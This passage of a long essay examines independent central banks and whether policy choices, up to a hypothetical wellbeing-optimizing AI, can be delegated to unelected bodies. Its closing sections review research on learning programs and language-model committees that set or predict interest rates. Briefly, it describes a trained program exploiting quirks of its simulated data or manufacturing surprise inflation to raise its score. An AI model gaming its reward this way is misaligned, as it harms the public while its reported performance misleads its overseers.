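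She only sketches both ideas and leaves the details to later research. Higher rates reduce inflation partly by weakening workers' bargaining position, so a job guarantee that made unemployment less frightening could make rate rises less effective. A committee with two politicians among its three members would also bring back the temptation to break promises about inflation.

### What "price stability" leaves open

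Central bankers often say they make no political choices because the law sets their goal and they only work out how to reach it. Van ’t Klooster tests this claim by tracing the steps through which officials carry out a legal mandate. They first define its aims in measurable terms and, if there are several, decide which takes priority. They then choose a strategy, including which tools to use. At regular meetings, they set the policy rate or another variable they control directly. Finally, they decide which assets to buy and what to accept as security for loans. Regular rate-setting is the step most like experts solving a technical problem, but even there their strategy rarely gives them one right answer, because nobody knows the exact state of the economy.

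The ECB's mandate left much for the bank to decide. In 1998 its governing council announced in a press release that price stability meant inflation below 2%, and in 2003 it changed the aim to "below, but close to, 2%". The bank must lend against "adequate" security, and it decides what is adequate. The council can adopt new methods of monetary control by a two-thirds majority. The bank must also support the European Union's general economic policies to help achieve objectives that include peace and linguistic diversity.

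In Australia, officials have effectively decided which of the central bank's legal goals comes first. Morris notes that the law long gave the bank three aims without ranking them: a stable currency, full employment, and the prosperity and welfare of the people. In the early 1990s the bank's governor began promoting an inflation target of 2–3%, which the government formally adopted in 1996. When the bank assessed its record on stable prices and full employment in its 2021 annual report, it checked only whether inflation had averaged 2–3%. Ministers had agreed to the target, but Parliament had not debated whether controlling inflation should come before employment.

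Vague mandates can also make officials less candid. A central banker who worries that bond purchases increase inequality has no legal basis for weighing that harm against the benefits. Van ’t Klooster argues that the banker must either present the concern as one about price stability or ignore it, so the public never hears the real argument.

This objection applies less to the Bank of England, since ministers define its inflation target. But in 2016 the Bank still had to decide how much unemployment to risk to keep inflation at 2%. A legislature could write a more detailed law, as Germany did when it specified which assets the Bundesbank could trade, but it could not foresee every choice. An order to raise average life satisfaction would leave an AI even more to decide. If the AI kept one clinic open late by closing another, it would have to decide whose satisfaction to raise, and the average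 would not show who had lost.

### When a legislature may delegate a political choice

One could conclude that elected politicians should set interest rates themselves. In 1964 the economist Paul Samuelson told the US Congress that America had no place for a central bank "answerable for its decisions and conduct only to its own discretion". He thought unelected officials could advise, as long as elected officials could reverse their decisions.

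Van 't Klooster agrees that central bankers make political choices but rejects Samuelson's conclusion. He argues that there are too few elected politicians to make every such choice, and that many lack the time or expertise. Samuelson's principle, applied consistently, would also rule out independent competition authorities and environmental commissions. Van 't Klooster's main reason is that whether to delegate is itself a political question, and a constitutional ban would stop voters and their representatives from choosing an independent central bank.

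He proposes that elected governments justify delegation as an exchange in which they give up some power to pursue their own economic aims and should get better monetary policy in return. This was fairly easy to argue before 2008. Central banks mainly used one blunt tool for a goal that few people disputed, so governments seemed to lose little, and specialists understood the tool better than ministers did.

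With the newer tools, a government gives up more by delegating to a central bank, because it might well want to choose which industries receive cheap credit. It also gains less, because expertise in inflation and financial markets does not qualify anyone to judge between industries or decide how much inequality is acceptable. Van 't Klooster concludes that independence in its present form needs reform. The law could list more goals and specify how to weigh them, governments could have more say over the tools, and central banks could recruit from a wider range of professions. He expects that a combination of these reforms will be necessary but leaves the choice to elected governments.

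His test gives no common scale for comparing lost control with better policy, and he acknowledges that both are hard to measure. The test also gives different results for different central banks. The ECB is an unusually difficult case because it serves many governments at once. The Bank of England's regular votes concern a single interest rate and a target set by ministers, so they resemble the older kind of decision, which is easier to justify.

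### A legislature that keeps coming back

Leah Downey, a political theorist at Cambridge, thinks the legislature's power to change the law, which defenders of independence often cite, offers little protection if nobody uses it. In her book *Our Money* (2024), she accepts that the Federal Reserve may be acting legally and with proper authority. But she worries that legislators who leave monetary policy alone for decades stop understanding it and can no longer imagine alternatives.

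In 2003, for example, a journalist asked John Howard, then Australia's prime minister, about the pain that higher rates were causing mortgage holders. "I'm not here to explain the Reserve Bank's decision," he replied, according to Morris, though his government had the legal power to overrule it.

Downey's remedy is "iterative governance", which Just Money, a website about money and law, summarises as the legislature "knowing and regularly showing its power over policy". Congress would continually manage its delegation of power and remain responsible for it. In her view, a state can then use experts without letting them rule.

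Her reforms would change much more than the timetable. Hughes writes in *Banking on Democracy* that Congress might regularly renew the Federal Reserve's charter, the law that gives it its powers. Congress might also make some kinds of credit cheaper than others, for instance by favouring mortgages over private equity, or by lowering the cost of green technology, a border wall or a military campaign. According to Pino (2025) in *Should Politicians Control the Money Supply?*, the reforms would also give people accounts at the Federal Reserve, turn its regional banks into development banks and stop private banks from creating money, which they now do whenever they make a loan.

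Hughes replies that Congress plays an active role. Since 1980 it has changed which banks the Federal Reserve regulates, required it to run stress tests, and enabled it to buy corporate debt and lend to medium-sized businesses. He thinks constant intervention would take time and make policy less effective, and that legislators should set a goal, hire capable people and hold them to account. His examples show that Congress often adjusts the Federal Reserve's powers, but none of them changed the goals of monetary policy, so they only partly answer Downey's complaint.

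Pino also objects that giving voters more control might not produce the policies Downey favours. Downey suggests that inflation may do less harm than economists assume, but voters hate it more than almost anything else, except perhaps unemployment. Their hatred of inflation also complicates the case for independence, because it gives politicians a reason to keep inflation low themselves. That reason is weaker when the inflation will arrive only after an election. Before the 1972 election, President Richard Nixon pressed the Federal Reserve's chairman, Arthur Burns, to stimulate the economy. Burns complied, and on Pino's account the resulting inflation came in 1973.

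Pino also thinks that Downey neglects Kydland and Prescott's argument about broken promises. How much this weakens her proposal depends on what the legislature decides and how often. Rogoff's defence of independence requires the rules to outlast most wage agreements. A charter renewed every five or ten years would largely meet that requirement, but it would not be met if Congress adjusted interest rates every few months. Britain already has a mild version of regular review, since ministers restate the Bank of England's mandate every year.

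Downey's critics also question whether a democracy must keep every important matter within the legislature's reach. Pino compares independent central banks with the US Bill of Rights, which protects free speech even when most voters would rather restrict it. Morris draws the opposite conclusion from a similar comparison. She argues that a bill of rights protects people with too little power to protect themselves, whereas central bank independence protects the owners of financial assets, who already have plenty of power. Her distinction is useful, but whether it counts against independence depends on who would suffer most from higher inflation, and she accepts that a rising cost of living can hurt everyone.

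### Why knowing better does not make someone the boss

Even if central bankers did know best, that alone would not oblige other people to obey them. The political scientist Robert Dahl, in *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), used the word "guardianship" for rule by the people best qualified to govern, an ideal that goes back to Plato. He accepted that specialists know things that most voters do not. But governing also requires moral judgements about which aims matter and how much of one to give up for another, and technical training does not supply them. For example, an economist who has estimated how many jobs a rate rise will eliminate still needs a moral judgement to decide whether lower inflation justifies losing them.

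Dahl did not object to using experts. A patient who relies on a doctor's advice can still refuse treatment or find another doctor. Guardianship differs because citizens give up final control. By that standard, the Bank of England is a delegate as long as Parliament can realistically change the law. The ECB is closer to a guardian, because no single electorate can change its mandate.

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund conceded more to the experts, allowing that some people may have better moral judgement as well as better technical knowledge. But he argued that being right would not give them authority, which implies a duty to obey and not just a reason to listen. He called inferring authority from expertise the expert/boss fallacy. He thought that political authority needs a justification that all reasonable people could accept. Reasonable people can disagree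 about who the experts are and suspect them of biases that nobody has yet identified. The link between central bankers' careers and the interest rates they prefer suggests that such suspicions have some basis.

Defenders of independence reply, with good reason, that central bankers get their authority from a legislature, not from their expertise. This answers Estlund's question, but only for choices that the legislature plausibly delegated. Where the law is vague, or nobody has reconsidered it for decades, officials have to rely more on their expertise to justify what they do, and Estlund's question applies again. Even an AI system with an excellent forecasting record would need the same kind of authorisation.

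Neither book offers a design for central banks, but Dahl suggested a way for ordinary citizens to deal with complex policies. About a thousand people, chosen at random, would study an issue for perhaps a year with the help of specialists and announce their conclusions. The group would work alongside the existing legislature. It could advise on how much unemployment to risk for lower inflation, though it would be too slow to set interest rates.

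### Friedman's fixed rule

Unlike most critics of independence, who want elected politicians to have more control, Friedman wanted both politicians and central bankers to have less. As Morris recounts, in a 1962 essay, *Should There Be an Independent Monetary Authority?*, he found it unacceptable in a democracy to give so much power to officials "free from any kind of direct, effective political control". He also thought it dangerous for a whole economy to depend on the judgement of a few people, who could make disastrous mistakes even with good intentions.

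Friedman also complained that independence lets everyone avoid blame. He had read every annual report of the Federal Reserve since 1913, and van ’t Klooster quotes his amused description of them. In good years, the Fed used the reports to praise the power of monetary policy and the skill of the people in charge, and in depressions it used them to explain that monetary policy was only one tool among many, with very limited power.

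Friedman's alternative was a law requiring the money supply to grow at a fixed rate each year. This would address several of the critics' objections, because officials would have few value judgements to make, legislators would know exactly what they had ordered, and anyone could check whether the central bank had obeyed. But a fixed rule also creates winners and losers, and in a recession nobody could relax it to help people who were losing their jobs. Rogoff pointed out that changes in the demand for money can also make such a rule outdated, and then someone has to decide when to replace it.

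Pino considers a fixed rule superior in theory but unlikely to be adopted. Economists cannot agree on what the rule should be, and he doubts that the public would accept automated monetary policy with "no human beings calling the shots". The public could also resist a wellbeing-optimizing AI, which would be less predictable than a fixed rule. For monetary policy, Pino settles for independent central bankers, who he believes will make smaller mistakes than politicians would.

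## The case for running other policies in the same way

Alan Blinder, an economist who had helped set US interest rates, thought that setting them was much like making other political choices. He concluded that if officials could properly decide interest rates, perhaps they should decide some other policies as well. Many critics of independent central banks see the same resemblance but argue that it is a reason not to leave interest rates to officials.

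### Blinder's question about taxes

Blinder joined the White House Council of Economic Advisers in 1993 and became vice chairman of the Federal Reserve in 1994. At the White House, discussions that began with the merits of a policy soon turned to which interest groups would fight it. At the Fed, his colleagues considered it rude to talk about party politics. He attributed the difference to the Fed's insulation from politics, since he did not believe its officials were smarter or more honest.

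*Is Government Too Political?* (1997) gives three reasons for keeping interest rates away from politicians. The first, which it treats as the least important, is that setting rates takes some technical skill. The second is that the effects are slow to appear, so good decisions need patience. The third is that fighting inflation raises unemployment before it brings any benefit, which tempts politicians facing an election to put it off.

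Blinder had often defended the Fed in this way before he noticed that his reasons applied about as well to taxes. Suppose Congress is considering cutting the capital gains tax, which people pay on profits from selling assets such as shares. Estimating how much the cut would increase investment takes technical skill. The full effect could take years to appear, and in the meantime households and firms would bear the cost of rearranging their finances. Yet Congress decides tax policy itself, including the details.

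A capital gains tax cut favours the wealthy, and deciding whether more investment would justify that takes a value judgment as well as technical skill. But Fed officials also make value judgments when they weigh jobs against inflation. The one important difference Blinder found was that people think of monetary policy as affecting the whole economy, whereas tax details help or harm particular groups. He could not decide whether this strengthened or weakened the case for delegating tax policy. Lobbyists do the most damage when a decision singles out winners, which is a reason to use independent officials, but choosing winners and losers is also a job for elected politicians.

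The parallel between tax policy and monetary policy is weakest on the temptation to break promises. A government that promises low taxes on factories may be tempted to raise them once firms have built the factories, much as it may be tempted to create surprise inflation. But many other tax rules, such as a deduction for gifts to charity, involve much less of this temptation. Tucker's conditions for delegation would therefore exclude much of what Blinder had in mind.

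Blinder sketched an independent tax authority, though he did not quite endorse the idea. Congress would decide whether to tax income or spending, how much to redistribute, and whether to encourage activities such as buying a home. Appointees with fixed terms would work out the details and publish their reasoning. Congress could let them make limited decisions themselves, or it could vote on their whole package without amending it. Blinder thought this might make politicians more accountable, because they would have to state aims that they now leave implicit in a jumble of tax rules.

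He offered two precedents. Congress had let a commission choose which military bases to close, keeping only a single vote on the whole list, and it often handled trade agreements similarly. Both cases show that legislators will sometimes let others make painful choices, but they are weak precedents for copying the Fed because Congress kept the final vote and each decision was made only once. A tax authority that changed rates several times a year would have far more power, as would a wellbeing-optimizing AI that changed services every day.

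*Bank on Democracy*, a response by the political scientists Sheri Berman and Kathleen McNamara, draws the opposite conclusion from Blinder, arguing that short-term thinking and special interests distort policy in countless areas, so monetary policy is not distinctive enough to deserve special treatment. The resemblance between monetary and tax policy cannot settle this dispute, because it supports giving officials neither policy as much as it supports giving them both. Settling it requires an account of which tasks officials do better.

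### Pass marks and top marks

*Bureaucrats or Politicians?* (Alesina and Tabellini, 2007) compares politicians with bureaucrats, meaning top officials such as the head of a central bank. In its model, the two are equally able but have different goals. A politician wants to be re-elected, which only requires voters to be more satisfied than they would expect to be with a challenger. A bureaucrat wants to appear as able as possible, to get a future job or a good reputation.

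Their basic equation can be written as

result = ability + effort + luck

Even the policymakers do not know their own ability in advance, and other people see only the result. How hard policymakers try depends on how much an extra unit of effort would improve their prospects. For the bureaucrat, that improvement equals the share of the variation in results that comes from ability rather than luck, while for the politician it is the increase in the chance of winning.

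Suppose that luck has a standard deviation of 1, and that a reputation for ability is worth as much to the bureaucrat as office is to the politician. If ability varies little, with a standard deviation of 0.5, an extra unit of effort is worth 0.2 to the bureaucrat and 0.36 to the politician, so the politician works harder. If ability varies widely, with a standard deviation of 2, the extra effort is worth 0.8 to the bureaucrat and 0.18 to the politician. Results are then a good guide to ability, which gives the bureaucrat more reason to impress people. The politician has less reason to try, because he or she will probably win or lose by a wide margin anyway.

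Bureaucrats therefore suit difficult tasks that few people do well, while politicians suit tasks that most people could do with enough effort. Alesina and Tabellini add that fellow specialists can judge technical work better than voters. Foreign policy fits this part of the theory poorly, because it takes unusual ability but politicians nearly always run it.

### Dividing a cake

The model's answer is less clear when the task is to divide something among voters. Suppose that a typical challenger would produce a cake worth 12 for three voters. Nobody knows how the challenger would divide it, so each voter expects 4. The incumbent can win with less effort by producing a cake worth only 8 and giving 4 to each of two voters and nothing to the third.

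A bureaucrat divides public money better than a politician if the law can define a fair division and people can trust the bureaucrat to follow it. If the bureaucrat divides the money arbitrarily, cautious voters are safer with the politician, who must at least satisfy a majority. Alesina and Tabellini cite a study of two Indian bodies that distributed money among the states. The independent body's payments matched the stated aims of fairness more closely than those of the body that included politicians.

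The second part of their work, Alesina and Tabellini (2008), deals with policymakers with several tasks. Politicians are preferable when the public may change its mind, because an official with a fixed goal will keep pursuing it after people have stopped wanting it. Politicians are also better at compensating people who lose from a policy. Alesina and Tabellini's 2005 draft gives the example of a badly needed highway that would harm nearby property owners. A politician can make a deal that includes compensation, but an official told to build the best highway has no authority to do so.

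Officials are preferable when politicians would break promises or neglect the future, or when a small group has a great deal to gain from the policy. An industry can legally donate to a politician's campaign, but it would have to bribe an official to influence them. This advantage depends on honest law enforcement, and officials may still favour firms that could employ them later.

Politicians can partly address changing preferences by revising the official's goal, as British ministers can when they restate the Bank of England's mandate each year. But the official becomes less independent the more often and more precisely they do this.

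### Interest rates, carbon prices and wellbeing

A carbon price is a charge for each tonne of carbon dioxide that a firm or household emits. The table applies Alesina and Tabellini's criteria to interest rates, a carbon price and the hypothetical wellbeing programme.

| | Interest rates | Carbon price | Wellbeing programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical skill | High | High | High for forecasting, lower for many local decisions |
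| Goal that a law can state | An inflation rate | A limit on emissions | An average survey score |
| Stability of what people want | High for low inflation | Lower, since support can fall when energy bills rise | High for better lives, lower for any particular mix of services |
| Temptation to break promises | Strong | Strong | Weak for most changes |
| Who may lose | Borrowers and people who lose their jobs | Drivers, heavy industry and people in draughty homes | People whose local service is cut back |
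| Small groups with much at stake | Some, such as banks | Many, such as energy and steel firms | Few, mainly contractors and staff |

Carbon pricing has a problem much like the one in Kydland and Prescott's theory. A steelmaker might build a cleaner plant only if it expects a high carbon price for 20 years. Once the plant is built, a government could cut the price to please voters and still get the cleaner steel. The steelmaker can foresee this, so it may not build. An independent body could make the promise of a high price more believable, while legislators still set the emissions limit and decided how to compensate people who lost out. Tucker's objection to delegating environmental policy would still apply.

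The case for running the wellbeing programme this way is weaker. Few people make costly commitments because they expect a clinic to stay open until eight, so a minister who changes the hours is not exploiting anyone's trust. An average score also does not determine how to divide a fixed budget fairly.

In their draft, Alesina and Tabellini assume that a legislature cannot simply tell an official to maximise welfare, and they reject judging the official by an opinion poll because that would turn the official into a politician. This objection does not apply exactly to a life satisfaction survey, in which people rate their own lives rather than whoever runs public services. But a delegate judged by the survey would still have a politician's incentive to time improvements for just before it was taken.

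### Fiscal councils: forecasts without control of taxes

Governments have copied parts of the central bank model, but usually without giving the new bodies the power to decide policy. The most common example is the fiscal council, a public body that produces or checks budget forecasts and reports on whether the government is keeping to its own limits on borrowing or debt. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) counted 54 fiscal councils at the end of 2024. The IMF's data cover the councils' legal powers, not how well they work.

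Britain's version is the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which Parliament created in 2011 to examine and report on whether the public finances are sustainable. It produces the official forecasts and assesses whether the government is likely to meet its fiscal rules. It cannot change taxes, and the law bars it from examining the effects of alternative policies. Since 2024, ministers have had to request an OBR assessment before announcing very large tax or spending measures, except in emergencies. If they don't, the OBR can produce one anyway.

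MPs have more control over who leads the OBR, which advises, than over who leads the Bank of England, which makes policy decisions. When Rachel Reeves nominated a new OBR chair in June 2026, the Treasury Committee had the final say, according to Civil Service World's *Imperial College professor nominated by Reeves as next OBR chair* (2026). The committee can question a new governor of the Bank but has no veto.

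Advice can still restrict what a government does. In September 2022 Liz Truss's government announced large tax cuts without an OBR forecast. Investors sold government bonds, borrowing costs jumped, and ministers soon reversed most of the cuts. The missing forecast was only one of the investors' worries, but later governments have had good reason to avoid repeating the episode.

This influence has brought complaints that the OBR is too powerful. The Treasury Committee's *The Office for Budget Responsibility* (2026) reports that MPs began an inquiry in December 2025, after the OBR's chair resigned because outsiders had gained early access to one of its reports. In *Don’t shoot the messenger* (2026), the committee's summary of the findings, the MPs warned politicians not to blame the forecaster for hard choices. They thought calls for reform often came from a wish to spend more, and rejected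 any fundamental change to the OBR's independence.

### Carbon prices: proposals and repeals

In 2003 the economists Dieter Helm, Cameron Hepburn and Richard Mash proposed giving an independent agency powers over carbon policy, because firms would not trust politicians to maintain it. In 2020 a working group led by Janet Yellen and Mark Carney, both former central bankers, suggested "carbon councils" that would adjust climate policies to meet targets set by governments. Both proposals would give the new bodies instrument independence but not goal independence.

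Governments have generally kept control of these decisions. Britain's Climate Change Committee, created by a 2008 law, recommends limits on emissions for five-year periods. Ministers propose the limits and Parliament approves them. Ministers who depart from the committee's advice must explain why, but the committee cannot overrule them or set a carbon price.

The European Union adopted a formula, instead of an agency, to adjust the supply of permits in its carbon market without a vote. Firms covered by the market need a permit for each tonne they emit, and since 2019 the formula has held back permits from auction when too many are in circulation. This is similar to the rule Friedman wanted for money. Legislators wrote the formula and have since revised it.

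Politicians have given investors reason to doubt their promises on carbon pricing. Australia abolished its carbon price in 2014, two years after introducing it, and Canada ended its consumer carbon charge in 2025. An independent authority could have resisted pressure for a temporary cut in the price, but it probably could not have survived a newly elected majority that had campaigned to abolish it.

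### The Welsh commissioner

The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales is the nearest existing office to a wellbeing delegate. A 2015 law requires Welsh public bodies, including ministers, councils and health boards, to set wellbeing objectives and consider the long-term effects of their decisions. Ministers appoint the commissioner for a single seven-year term, which provides some insulation from political pressure.

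The law defines wellbeing through seven broad goals, including prosperity, health, equality and a thriving Welsh language. Ministers choose the indicators used to track progress. The commissioner can advise a public body, review how it considers future generations and recommend changes. The body must take all reasonable steps to follow a recommendation unless it has a good reason not to or chooses another way to address the problem. It must also publish its response. The commissioner cannot overturn a decision or move money between services.

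For example, Sophie Howe, the first commissioner, opposed a plan to build a new stretch of the M4 motorway around Newport. In 2019 the First Minister, Mark Drakeford, cancelled the road because of its cost and its effect on the environment. Howe had made a public case that he could not easily ignore, but the decision was his, and he might have made it without her.

### Weak case or guarded power

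Legislatures let independent bodies make some decisions outside monetary policy. Blinder mentioned the US agencies that approve medicines and regulate financial markets, but he thought none had the Fed's full authority over a whole area of policy. In a later essay, Blinder (2024) still considered the Fed "remarkably apolitical" and saw little sign that economists had gained influence over the rest of government.

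Alesina and Tabellini (2005), in *Why Do Politicians Delegate?*, suggest that self-interest explains much of the pattern. In their model, politicians who care only about holding office and its rewards keep control of redistribution because it helps them build a majority. They have a reason to delegate risky tasks, since cautious voters punish bad luck more than they reward good luck, and an official can take the blame. Voters cannot correct a bad choice about delegation by voting the government out, because they expect the challenger to make the same choice.

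The theory fits the contrast between interest rates, whose effects are uncertain, and taxes, which politicians can use to reward supporters. It does not explain the timing of delegation, because monetary policy was already risky in the 1970s, when most governments still controlled it.

Politicians may also refuse to delegate redistribution on principle, so the most useful cases for identifying self-interest are those in which the public would probably gain from delegation and politicians still refuse it. Alesina and Tabellini put detailed tax provisions in this group, and a carbon price under a limit set by the legislature comes close. Self-interest plausibly explains both. However, Alesina and Tabellini consider it risky to remove the welfare state from politics, because it redistributes so widely and people who lose may need compensation. A programme that rations clinics and help for jobseekers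 resembles the welfare state in many ways, so a legislature could have good reasons to delegate only advice.

Advisory bodies also suit politicians who want someone to blame. A Chancellor can attribute an unpopular tax rise to the OBR's forecast while still making every decision about taxes. The large number of fiscal councils therefore does not show that stronger agencies would fail, since governments have rarely tried them.

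Requiring public bodies to respond to advice, as Wales does, works when a commissioner makes a few recommendations at a time. A wellbeing-optimizing AI could propose changes every day in every town. Managers who had to respond to each one would soon approve many unread, and the AI would then in practice be making decisions, though it had legal power only to advise.

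## The case for giving an AI such a mandate

A legislature that expects managers to approve an AI's proposals without reading them might do better to openly give the AI the power to decide, with a mandate and limits. The argument has five steps, and no single writer defends all of them.

1. Legislatures already let unelected officials use their judgement under a mandate. Blinder and Tucker both defend this for interest rates, and Blinder thought the same reasoning might extend to taxes.
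2. An AI can respond faster than a committee, and more consistently. Kazinnik and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *AI and the Fed*, make the claim about speed, but only for gathering and analysing data. The claim about consistency comes from Platformonomics' *Bringing the Federal Reserve into the Agentic Era*, a satirical blog post of January 2026 that nominates an AI to run the Federal Reserve.
3. An AI has no career to advance and no election to win. The satire implies this when it prefers an AI to "political hacks". The research on AI rate-setting contains no serious defence of the claim, and some of it points the other way.
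4. Engineers can log what goes into an AI and what comes out, and can run a decision again. Dubey, Gupta and Agarwal (2026), in *Grounding Large Language Models in DSGE Simulators for Policy Generation and Forecasting*, designed their simulated economies to allow this. Their purpose was reproducible research, and they do not present replay as a form of accountability.
5. An AI with a mandate, a duty to disclose and an override would therefore be at least as acceptable as a committee. The satire combines these three safeguards, but no serious source draws the conclusion. Kazinnik and Brynjolfsson want people to keep ultimate responsibility.

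The conclusion doesn't follow from the first four steps alone. People may accept a committee partly because they can follow its reasoning, and the reasoning of an AI that understands far more than its overseers could be harder to follow. The argument also assumes that an AI would set policy well, which researchers have begun to test for interest rates.

### Programs that learn by trial and error

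In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a score and gradually learns to choose the actions that lead to higher scores. Letting it practise on a real economy would be unacceptable, so researchers build simulated ones.

In *Optimal monetary policy using reinforcement learning*, Hinterlang and Tänzer (2021) fitted two simulated economies to US data from 1987 to 2007, each with one equation for inflation and one for output. The first used linear equations, so an extra percentage point on the interest rate always had the same effect. The second used small neural networks, which allow the effect to vary with circumstances, and matched the data better. Every quarter, a reinforcement learning program received the figures for inflation and output and set the interest rate. It lost points for missing 2% inflation and for letting output stray from its normal level.

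The simplest version of the program learned a formula much like the one that the economist John Taylor proposed in 1993. Taylor's rule is

interest rate = 1 + 1.5 × inflation + 0.5 × output gap

where the output gap is how far output is above normal, in per cent. In the neural-network economy, the program arrived at

interest rate = 0.86 + 1.35 × inflation + 0.78 × output gap

With inflation at 3% and output 1% above normal, Taylor's rule gives an interest rate of 6% and the learned rule gives about 5.7%. Once training ends, such a program is a fixed rule that anyone can check, and it leaves no more room for discretion than Friedman's rule for the money supply.

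Hinterlang and Tänzer then reran the two decades under different rules. The table shows the average loss for each, so lower numbers are better. The "balanced approach" is a version of Taylor's rule that responds twice as strongly to output.

| What sets the interest rate | Linear economy | Neural-network economy |
|---|---|---|
| The Federal Reserve's actual decisions | 1.91 | 1.91 |
| Taylor's rule | 1.96 | 7.36 |
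| Balanced approach | 2.21 | 1.29 |
| Best learned formula | 1.80 | 1.18 |
| Best learned rule of a more flexible kind | – | 1.04 |

In the neural-network simulation, the learned formulas cut the loss by more than 35% compared with the Federal Reserve's actual record, and the flexible rules cut it by more than 43%. In the linear simulation, the best improvement was 6%. Taylor's rule did about as well as the Federal Reserve in one simulation and far worse in the other. Much of the apparent gain therefore depends on which simulation is closer to the real economy.

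In the neural-network economy, raising interest rates when output is below normal oddly makes inflation go up. Hinterlang and Tänzer suspect that this reflects the unusual 1990s, when inflation fell while output recovered. A program trained in this economy could have learned to exploit a peculiarity of that decade. It also had hindsight, because Hinterlang and Tänzer tested it on the same 20 years that they had used to build the economy.

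The flexible rules scored best but are the hardest to explain. Hinterlang and Tänzer acknowledge that a central bank needs credibility and might have to give up some performance to get it. A legislature that insisted on clear reasons might therefore have to accept a rule that performs worse.

Wang, Feinstein and Chen (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Monetary Policy Under Macroeconomic Uncertainty*, compared nine learning methods in a linear economy fitted to US data from 1955 to 2025. The simplest method sorted economic conditions into 1,512 types and kept a table of how well raising the interest rate by half a point, cutting it by half a point or leaving it alone had worked in each type. It scored about 10% better than Taylor's rule and also beat more elaborate methods, including a neural network.

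Scores varied so much from run to run that Wang and colleagues called the gap between the two top-ranked methods negligible. A policy of never changing the interest rate did about as well as one of the learning methods and better than another. Wang and colleagues concluded that such programs could support decisions but were not ready to make them.

A program's score also depends on how long a period the score covers. Dubey and colleagues plan to train a small language model in six simulated economies, but have not yet reported the main results. Before training, they tried some actions by hand. In a simulated recession, cutting interest rates worsened the short-term score, and a bigger cut worsened it more, although a cut might help later. A program trained on such scores could learn to favor doing nothing. The wellbeing-optimizing AI would have the same problem with job-search support, whose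 benefits are also slow to appear.

### What happens when people know the rule

The most serious gap in these trial-and-error experiments is that the simulated public never reacts to a change of rule. Firms and workers in 1995 based their prices and wages partly on how they expected the Federal Reserve to behave. If a program had been in charge, they would have learned how it set policy and adjusted, and equations fitted to their old behaviour would no longer have held. Economists call this objection the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who set it out in 1976.

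The worked example based on Barro and Gordon's model shows that a program can score well in training and then do harm in practice. A program trained on people who always expect zero inflation would learn to create inflation of 1.33%, which cuts the loss by a third. But when real people come to expect that rate, output returns to normal and the loss rises to 4.89, compared with 4 if inflation had stayed at zero. If the program keeps adjusting, it will end up with the full inflation bias. Hinterlang and Tänzer's program targeted normal output, so it was not rewarded for creating surprise inflation in this way, but it too was trained on people whose habits never changed.

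Hinterlang and Tänzer thought the problem was minor because the Federal Reserve was already more or less targeting inflation in those years. They also tested their formulas in 11 standard economic models, most of which let people's expectations respond to the rule. In these models, the formula that had done best in the neural-network economy did 11% worse than Taylor's rule at keeping inflation and output steady. A second learned formula, which also used the previous quarter's figures, did 19% better than Taylor's. So a learned rule can still do well when people adapt to it, but scores in a fixed economy poorly predicted which rule would. Hinterlang and Tänzer could not test the flexible rules this way.

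Some experiments on taxes do let the public learn. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes the AI Economist, a 2022 system in which one program learns to set taxes while simulated workers learn how much to work. Training is unstable because each side keeps changing the problem the other is trying to solve, so the designers had to introduce taxes gradually.

In a simulation with four workers, the taxes an AI learned to set did 8% better than a standard formula on one measure of welfare and 12% better on a measure that combined equality with productivity. The most skilled workers also learned to avoid tax by shifting income between periods. Rawat calls the results suggestive, partly because the ranking depends on which measure of welfare the designers choose.

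People would adapt to the wellbeing-optimizing AI as well. If it kept clinics open late wherever the waiting room was full in the evening, some patients who could have come in the morning would start coming after work. The evening crowd would grow, and the AI might extend the hours again. Past data on clinic visits would not show this, because visits had never affected opening hours so quickly.

### Programs that imitate the committee

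Other researchers have used language models to predict what the Federal Reserve will do. *FedSight AI* (Hou, Rao and colleagues, 2025) describes a small simulation of the Fed's rate-setting committee, the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC). One AI agent worked out what financial markets expected, a second drew up three options, and three more debated them and voted. The best version matched 15 of the 16 decisions (93.75%) in 2023 and 2024. In the one it missed, it got the direction right but the size wrong by a quarter of a percentage point.

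The agents had a good deal of help, including the odds that markets gave to each outcome two days before the meeting and the real committee members' own forecasts of interest rates. Always predicting no change would have been right nine times out of 16. The underlying model, GPT-4o, had training data up to October 2023, which may have included reports of some of the meetings.

FedSight also bears on the claim that an AI would be consistent. Hou and colleagues ran each meeting five times, and about 7% of the votes differed from the same agent's usual vote on the same information. Engineers could reduce this variation by removing the model's randomness or recording it, but they would also have to keep using the same model, because the researchers warn that a new version could produce different results.

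Kazinnik and Sinclair (2025), in *FOMC In Silico*, simulated the Federal Reserve's July 2025 meeting with 12 AI agents, each playing a real member using that person's biography, speeches and past positions. The agents agreed unanimously in the ordinary version. When the simulation included a president who was publicly attacking the chair and wanted lower rates, at least one agent dissented in 88% of the simulated meetings, but the average interest rate fell only from 4.42% to 4.38%.

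The dissenter was the simulated Christopher Waller, whom the researchers had treated as the most likely next chair. They had designed the simulation so that voting for higher rates hurt an ambitious member's career prospects more than voting for lower ones. The experiment therefore shows how ambition could divide a committee, but not that AI agents develop ambitions of their own.

A 2026 version is more relevant to whether an AI would resist political pressure. In *FOMC In Silico*, Kazinnik and Sinclair (2026) simulated a president demanding a rate one percentage point lower. When only the chair was pressured, the other agents outvoted the chair's proposal and the decision did not change. When every agent knew of the public demand, the committee's rate fell by about 0.1 percentage points, although the demand contained no economic news. A public demand for a higher rate raised it by a similar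 amount.

These agents had no jobs to lose, but they were imitating officials who do, and an AI with other instructions might ignore the president entirely. Still, the result is a reason to test whether an AI resists pressure instead of assuming it will because it has no career to protect.

Kazinnik and Sinclair also found that the choice of members mattered far more than the choice of chair. In a scenario with high inflation and rising unemployment, they replaced four of the 12 members either with officials known to prefer high rates or with officials known to prefer low ones. By the end of the year, the two committees' interest rates were 1.68 points apart. Whoever chose an AI delegate's model and wrote its instructions would have similar influence, so a legislature would need to control those choices as carefully as it controls appointments.

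### Predicting a decision and making a good one

Kazinnik and Sinclair tested their committee on 218 meetings from 2000 to June 2026. Its interest rate differed from the real one by an average of 0.083 percentage points, and it correctly predicted a rise, a cut or no change 91% of the time. Accuracy was similar for meetings after the model's training data ended, which suggests that the model was not just repeating decisions from its training data. They also used an early version of the system to record forecasts before two meetings in 2026, and both were wrong. It predicted a cut in April and a rise in June, but the Federal Reserve left rates unchanged both times. The finished version gets both meetings right, but it was run after the decisions were known.

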